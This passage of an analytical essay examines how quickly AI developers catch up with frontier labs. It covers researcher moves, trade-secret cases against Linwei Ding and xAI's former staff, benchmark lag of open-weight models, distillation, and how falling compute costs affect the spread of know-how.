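Researchers who leave to start a company can take this shared knowledge with them, and Anthropic is the clearest example. Senior OpenAI researchers, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded it in 2021. In March 2024, its Claude 3 Opus model beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks that Anthropic reported. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars by then, but it had much less money than Google or Meta, so its results are hard to explain by capital alone.

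Pay also suggests how much companies value experience. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, or about half as much after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI concludes that the companies with the most computing power probably also have the best staff. If so, money and know-how tend to occur in the same companies, and no history of those companies can fully separate the effects of the two. High pay is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a company may pay for talent, for reputation, or to keep someone away from a rival.

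Hiring rivals' researchers also has limits. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions, so the leaders also learn from the companies that hire their staff. Even a company that learned every detail of a rival's model on release day would still need to train its own, which might take three months, and the rival would keep working during that time.

### How long catching up took

| Company | Start of the attempt | First model at or near the top | Time taken |
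|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founding, 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | About 3 years |
| Google | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version), August 2024 | 1 year 8 months |
| xAI | Founding, March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | Just under 2 years |
| Meta | Hiring drive, June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months |

The times in the last column depend heavily on the starting dates in the second. Meta's time would be more than three years if counted from the first LLaMA in February 2023, and Google had been working on language models long before ChatGPT. "Near the top" is also generous for some of these models, and Muse Spark's place is based partly on later versions.

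With those reservations, the histories suggest that a rich company that could hire experienced people was able to catch up within about one to three years, although money did not guarantee success at the first attempt, as Llama 4 and Bard showed. This is much longer than the few months Collins's laser builders needed to get a laser working. Part of the difference is the time it takes to build data centres and train models.

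Nobody has tested how long a company with money but no experienced staff would take to reach the frontier. All four companies in the table had people who had already built large models. The table also leaves out companies that tried and gave up. Among those that succeeded, the effects of knowledge are hard to separate from those of luck, management and strategy. A training run can go badly by chance, as the experiments with different random seeds suggest, and a company that makes one or two very large runs a year has few chances to recover. Llama 4's problems might have come from bad luck, haste or a lack of knowledge, which are hard to tell apart from outside the company.

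### The theft of Google's files

Trade secret cases also provide evidence, because the company has to describe what it considers valuable. The best documented is the US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In that period he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another, Zhisuan.

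The files were mostly about how to run an AI supercomputer. They described Google's own chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a special network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one model. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia. The published descriptions don't mention training data, hyperparameters or post-training. The secrets would have helped a rival get more out of its chips, and a newcomer with equal funds would need that kind of knowledge too.

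Ding told others that the knowledge was valuable. A company document from November 2023, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and claimed that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". But he was looking for investors, so he had good reason to make the job sound easy.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft counts stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months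 in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he described as a systematic and brazen attempt to take Google's property.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction, and Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including the start-up incubator MiraclePlus. It accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money, but MiraclePlus denies having invested.

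What happened to the stolen files matters more to the question of know-how than the verdict does. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* describes Zhisuan as having developed a software platform to help train AI models. But according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers pointed to the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company off the ground. They also argued that Google had lost nothing.

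Zhisuan never had anything like the money or chips for a Google supercomputer, so its case is only weakly comparable to the laser story, in which a man had the documents and still could not build the machine. The files could have been worth a great deal to a company with the money and chips.

### xAI's suits over departing staff

xAI's cases concern something closer to the making of models. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted to stealing secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI as well. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* describes the claim that eight former employees had taken Grok's source code and other confidential information with them when they left.

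Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged any act by OpenAI itself, or any use of the secrets after the employees arrived. xAI filed a new version in March, and Lin dismissed it in June, this time without permission to amend. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), xAI had presented it as an attempt to obtain secrets when OpenAI did ordinary parts of hiring, such as asking Li about past projects and working out where he would fit best. Lin wrote that if such questions counted as encouraging theft, employers could be liable whenever they asked a candidate about earlier work.

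The ruling was about what xAI had managed to allege against OpenAI. The claim against Li is a separate suit. Lin did not have to decide whether the code was valuable or would have helped OpenAI, which already had its own models. By suing, xAI showed that it wanted to stop the departures, perhaps because of the code, or perhaps because it was losing people to a competitor that Musk was already suing over other matters.

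The case is more informative about how know-how can legally move between companies. OpenAI's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI was relying on "inevitable disclosure", the idea that someone who takes a similar job with a rival will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, and that California does not recognise this doctrine. Most leading American developers are based in California. A developer there can therefore sue someone who downloads its source code, but it cannot stop an engineer from joining a rival merely because she remembers which experiments failed.

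## How quickly followers and open models catch up

A company that cannot hire a rival's engineers can still study the rival's product. Once a model is on sale, anyone can measure how long competitors take to match it. This delay is easiest to measure when the competing model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and test its trained parameters. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which have far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic.

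### Measuring the lag

The usual method is to take an open model's score and look back for the first closed model that did at least as well. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the blogger yaroslavvb writes this as

lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60, so a model can be only a few months behind in time and still be much weaker than the leader.

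Epoch AI measures the lag with its own index, the ECI, which combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. In May 2026, Epoch AI (2026) reported an average of four months since January, or 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the lag looks about twice as long when judged by points. The lag for a single model can also differ from the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so by the formula above it was at least five months behind. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore means little.

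In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag in hacking ability. On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The models also attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

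AISI concludes that the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests.

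### Do benchmarks flatter the followers?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so CAISI can compare models even if they did not all take the same tests. CAISI reports the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

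DeepSeek had chosen which tests to report. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests whose questions are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both, with 73 on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench. PortBench may therefore be better at separating strong models from middling ones, and the wider gap there does not show that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public test.

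CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar difference between a developer's claims and private tests. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, as AISI had done on the short tasks.

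*How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the private coding benchmark WeirdML, is the widest comparison of public and private tests. It uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons. For each benchmark, the team measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score, usually at steps of 5 percentage points. The recent lag was about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

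Some of the extra lag on private tests may be an artefact of the testing. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI had access to one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models reach its thresholds early. The team also suspects, without much data, that the lag is even longer on real work, because large closed developers see more of what business customers need.

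How Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares with the best American models depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the part of a website that visitors see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report on the model was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". But in joint tests, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. They also asked the models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. K3 did not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

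Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was similarly uneven. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4 per cent on a test of exploiting them, where Mythos 5 scored 78. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. It also lists a lag of about seven months for open models on a test of reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that an independent ranking on difficult software projects put GLM-5.3 second, behind Fable 5.

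All these estimates count from a closed model's release, which may come long after the developer finished training it. In the Interconnects essay *GLM-5.3* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a closed developer holds a model back for three months and its follower releases immediately, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of seven.

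Forecasts of how the lag will change have not done well. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin gave this date little weight because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that closed developers jump ahead with each new kind of model and that open developers then close the gap, taking half as long each time. The paper counts only three such periods, so the pattern consists of two halvings.

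By late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* expected the Chinese lag to grow to as much as nine months, partly because the United States had tightened its rules on renting out chips. On 3 December, the day on Dborin's line, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, so money does not explain why Moonshot's model was ahead of Amazon's.

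### Inventing and replicating

A lag of a few months is surprising because the followers have so little computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. It could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, replicate their inventions, or train on their models' outputs. Any of these would close the gap only if it helped the poorer developer more than the richer one.

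A shortage of compute may encourage invention. DeepSeek developed an attention design that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and a developer with small training runs can risk trying an idea that might fail. But Ho thinks richer developers will probably innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and some inventions help more at large scale. He points out that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, though he admits that these inventions may not have needed much compute. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, reports training its larger model on eight chips in three and a half days, so a lack of compute can hardly have stopped others from inventing it.

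Followers can start replicating a result once they know it is possible. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but described the design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, a program with a similar design. They published it on the same day as DeepMind's full description of AlphaFold 2, so they had worked without knowing its exact design, loss functions or training tricks. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The missing details evidently mattered, though Epoch AI also estimates that the academics used about half as much training compute.

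OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, followed a similar course. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and showed that it did better when it reasoned longer, but hid its method and most of the reasoning text. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 4.3 months later. By comparison, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

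DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely. DeepSeek had published this method in early 2024, months before o1-preview came out, so the four months measure how fast a well-prepared company could follow. A newcomer without such a method might have taken much longer.

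Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Ho repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, the secret gave OpenAI very little protection against a developer of similar skill. But Ho doubts that replication can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, because the leaders copy the followers too, and open-weight models are particularly easy to study.

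### Training on a rival's answers

The third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". For a reasoning model it works roughly like this:

1. The developer collects questions of the kind it wants its model to handle, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the complete answers, with the working if the teacher shows it.
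3. It discards bad answers. For mathematics, a program can compare the final result with the known solution.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token, as in pretraining.

The student never has to stumble on a solution by trial and error, which is the expensive part of reinforcement learning.

Strictly speaking, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "so" 60 per cent, "therefore" 30 and "but" 10, a student trained on those probabilities learns in one step that "so" and "therefore" are both reasonable, while a student trained only on the finished text gets one of the three words and must learn the rest from other examples. Customers of a closed model usually see little more than the text, so a rival has to train on that.

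DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives the results on AIME (difficult competition mathematics), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options).

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
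| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of the teacher's ability in mathematics. The smallest scored nearly two-thirds lower than the teacher on AIME and not far above chance on GPQA. How much a student learns from its teacher therefore depends on its size and on the subject. Testing only on MATH would have made the smallest student look much better than it was.

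The training text contained about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. One pass over it with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. This excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain the student. Ho guesses that, across a wide range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but does not fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

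### The accusations

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. If each exchange was 10,000 tokens long, as Lambert assumes, the total would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times the text that DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

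Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry also suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's model did so much worse than American ones at exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers dispute the general claim that their progress came from distillation.

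Outsiders can check such claims only indirectly. One method compares the words and phrases that a model uses unusually often with those of other models. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence and has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data. Anthropic can see its own customers' traffic, but it competes with the companies it accused.

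Lambert does not think distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says the improvement came entirely from more post-training, with more varied tasks and more compute. A company cannot obtain the system used for that training by querying a rival's model.

### Copied ability and copied know-how

A developer that distils another developer's model trains its own model on the other's outputs. Those outputs do not show which text went into pretraining, how the reinforcement learning tasks worked, or which experiments failed. The developer may therefore match an existing model on a benchmark without knowing how to build its successor. As a result, a short lag between the leaders and their followers can make the leaders' understanding look more widespread than it is.

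Kimi K3's results would fit this explanation. Front-end code is easy to request from a closed model in large quantities, whereas American developers try to block requests for working attacks on a browser. But Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking, or had too little compute for long reinforcement learning runs. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) suggests that open models look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in people believing this. His evidence is AISI's finding that the lag was longer on the simulated network than on short tasks. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled on the network because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

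A better test would be to stop followers from distilling frontier models and see whether they slow down. Something like this began in late 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation by October, and that DeepSeek was having trouble because closed models hide their reasoning. But the American government restricted chip rentals at about the same time, so either could explain a longer lag.

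The lag can also make followers seem to know less than they do. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gives it 148.2 points on the ECI. xAI's Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, has 147.4 points and a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if that estimate is several times too high, Moonshot reached a similar score with a small fraction of xAI's training compute. Progress in the field during those months explains part of the difference, and distillation may explain more, but a company that knew only how to copy answers could hardly have trained such a large model. In the equal-funds test, Moonshot would get far more compute than it has now, and its lag might well shrink.

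### Projects that publish everything

Open-weight companies generally release the finished parameters and a technical report, but not the training text. A few projects disclose much more. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its training text, code, intermediate checkpoints and post-training data. Marin publicly registers its loss forecasts and documents experiments while they are still running. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a book-length guide in 2025 on how it trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model.

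The guide contains the sort of detail that the laser builders could get only by visiting each other. After about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than the team expected, given how its smaller predecessor had performed. The team found that chips sharing the work on a layer had all started from the same random seed, which made parts of the network too alike. They fixed the error and restarted the run, losing about a tenth of the planned training. Anyone who reads the guide can now avoid that mistake.

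These projects train models far below frontier scale. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. That is about a sixth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Marin has trained a model of the same size with about as much compute. According to Epoch AI, OLMo 3 outperformed the best open models of similar scale on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. But its training included distillation, so some of that efficiency came from other developers' work.

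A newcomer with equal funds could copy one of these projects in full and have a respectable small model within weeks of its chips arriving. But it would not know whether the same mix of training text still works best with 500 times the compute, or which faults appear only in much larger training runs. Frontier developers have probably learned much about both, and they publish little of it.

They also keep most of their reinforcement learning environments private. An environment consists of a task, a place for the model to work on it and a program that scores the result. For example, it might be a copy of a software project with a bug, plus a set of tests that pass once the bug is fixed. A developer may need huge numbers of these, and OLMo 3's public collection doesn't reveal which ones a frontier developer uses or in what proportions. But some are for sale. Lambert reports that American data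 companies have been selling to Chinese developers, which may be buying many of the same environments that American frontier developers use. To that extent, money can buy what followers lack, although Lambert cautions that the size of this trade is still very uncertain.

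## What happens to know-how as computing gets cheaper

Money can buy part of what a follower lacks, and the same money buys more every year because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better methods need less arithmetic for the same result. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out who benefits from such falls in cost.

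### Cheaper for everyone, including the leader

Pilz and colleagues model how a developer turns dollars into computation, at a rate that depends on its chips, and computation into performance, at a rate that depends on its methods. Both rates improve over time. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget, including the richest developer's, also buys higher performance each year (the performance effect).

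If a frontier developer, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist each keep their yearly spending constant, falling costs will let the frontier developer afford a model with a particular ability first, then the company, and eventually the hobbyist. By then the frontier developer will have abilities that neither of the others can afford.

Pilz and colleagues' reasoning about abilities also applies to much of the know-how behind them. People learn to train models of a certain size mainly by training them and seeing what goes wrong. When runs of that size become cheap, many more people can make the same mistakes and learn from them, so the know-how can spread quickly. But only the few companies that can pay for the largest runs of the day know what can go wrong in them.

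The leader's advantage shrinks if useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending on them gained almost nothing while everyone else caught up.

Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that everyone gets each improvement at once, which they admit is unrealistic. OpenAI, for example, published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrets to spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change employers. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which are probably cheaper for their own researchers than for outside customers.

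### A $100 million model three years later

An example with assumed values shows how large the two effects could be. Suppose that hardware cost falls 1.4-fold a year, that better methods cut the arithmetic needed 3-fold a year, and that the final training run of a frontier model costs $100 million today. Three years later, a model of the same ability would cost

$100 million / (1.4 × 3)^3 ≈ $1.35 million

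Suppose also that frontier developers increase their training compute 5-fold a year. After three years they use 125 times as much. Each operation is 2.7 times cheaper by then, so the cost of a frontier run rises about 46-fold, to $4.6 billion. A developer that still spends $100 million can train a far better model than before, but it used to match the frontier's compute and now uses about 46 times less.

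The $1.35 million figure applies only to a developer that knows the new methods. A developer that buys the cheaper chips but uses training methods from three years earlier would pay $36 million. In this example, three years of progress in know-how cuts the cost 27-fold. How much of that saving a newcomer gets depends on how much it can learn from publications, hiring and its own trials.

The assumed rates are close to the 1.4, 2.8 and 5 used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025). The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates for improvement in methods: 2.8-fold a year from Epoch AI, about 4-fold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about 3-fold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). These estimates agree less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's concerns the cost of training, while the one from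 *The Price of Progress* is based on the prices customers pay to run finished models.

A later estimate from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind is much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and fitted

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which Meta had trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

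The estimate of k comes from only three families of four models each. The estimated rate is 4-fold a year with the value from Llama 2 and 20-fold with the value from Llama 3.1. When Ho and colleagues also allowed for statistical error, the range widened to between 1-fold and 50-fold. The table shows what a $100 million capability would cost after three years at different rates, assuming hardware keeps improving 1.4-fold a year.

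| Yearly gain from better methods | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| 1× (no gain) | $36 million |
| 3× | $1.35 million |
| 6× | $169,000 |
| 10× | $36,000 |
| 50× | $292 |

The last row is absurd as a forecast. It depends on Llama 3.1 results that Ho and colleagues distrust, because they cannot explain why those models gained so little from extra compute. The first row is also hard to believe, since open-weight developers match frontier models within months using much less compute, although distillation accounts for some of that. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has since guessed a rate of 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Across that range, today's frontier abilities might in three years still be too expensive for most start-ups, or be cheap enough for a well-paid hobbyist.

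The 5-fold growth in frontier compute is also doubtful. That estimate covers 2010 to 2022, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that training runs are growing more slowly while companies have kept building data centres. If so, the leaders have more computing power for other work, such as experiments.

### Does the poorer developer catch up?

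On the assumed figures, the leader's advantage in compute grows without limit. But it may matter less and less, because each further tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a smaller amount. Gundlach and colleagues compared a developer that spends a fixed $1,000 on training with one that starts at the same level and increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. Both get cheaper chips and better methods. The difference in their losses is

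gap = A × m^(−α) − A × s^(−α)

where m and s are the effective compute of the poorer and richer developer, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The constant A sets the scale, and α is 0.155. At first the gap grows because the richer developer pulls ahead. Later it shrinks, because both models approach the loss that no amount of compute can remove. With these values it peaks after a little over three years, but with the exponent from an older scaling law, 0.057, the peak comes after about ten.

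*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, argues that the answer depends on what one measures. It proves that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, provided that the measure never falls as compute grows. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap usually lasts. It closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by only about 1 per cent when compute goes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

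One pair of models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose that each developer's model gets 10 per cent of the steps in a task wrong at the start, and that this error rate falls with effective compute as the loss does in the model above. If a task needs many steps in a row and one mistake ruins it, the length of task that a model can finish half the time is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the error rate. With the growth rates of Gundlach and colleagues, this gives:

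| Years | Error rate, fixed budget | Error rate, frontier | Gap in percentage points | Frontier's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3% | 2.9% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.17% | 1.0 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.003% | 0.14 | 52 |

After twenty years, a programmer who checks every step would hardly notice the difference between the two models, while one who wants to hand over a whole project would find the frontier model better by a wider margin every year. Fogelson and colleagues give chess as a real example. The best programs keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength is worthless to someone who only wants to beat people.

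Followers will probably catch up fully on skills that a team can more or less perfect, such as keeping a medium-sized training run stable. But there is no obvious limit to how good a company can get at finding the next improvement, so a lead in that could last.

The model assumes that better methods are available to every developer. Fogelson and colleagues call this a simplification and accept that a frontier developer may be able to keep its data, inventions or hardware to itself. The poorer developer would then improve more slowly, perhaps much more slowly, but they maintain that it would still eventually catch up on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress is shared.

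The gap does shrink in the long run, but this could take decades. In the example above, the gap in error rates falls to 1 percentage point after about ten years. If the poorer developer learned of so few new methods that it improved only 1.2-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, while the leader kept its full pace, this would take about 29 years, and the gap would peak at more than twice the size. Secrecy would therefore determine who leads for a generation, even though it wouldn't change the eventual outcome.

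Fogelson and colleagues warn that even where the gap eventually closes, it widens first. There is too little historical data to tell which phase the field is in. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap on MMLU-Pro between the best model overall and the best at a fixed low price had shrunk quickly. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call that evidence inconclusive. The gap they observed was widest in 2023 and 2024, whereas their model predicted a peak around 2027 for the 7-billion-parameter models they looked at.

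The model also leaves out where better methods come from. Its poorer developer does no research and receives improvements that others paid for. Real developers have to find at least some improvements through experiments, which also cost money.

### What developers spend on experiments

A developer with more money can buy more chips, test more ideas and so learn more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this with spending at two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

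| Developer and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 and first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

To estimate the shares, Denain and Wu listed the models each company released, allowing one quarter between training and release. They estimated the compute used for each model and converted it to dollars at typical rental prices. "Everything else" includes trial runs and unreleased models, but also the generation of synthetic training text, so it is an upper limit on what these companies spent on finding things out.

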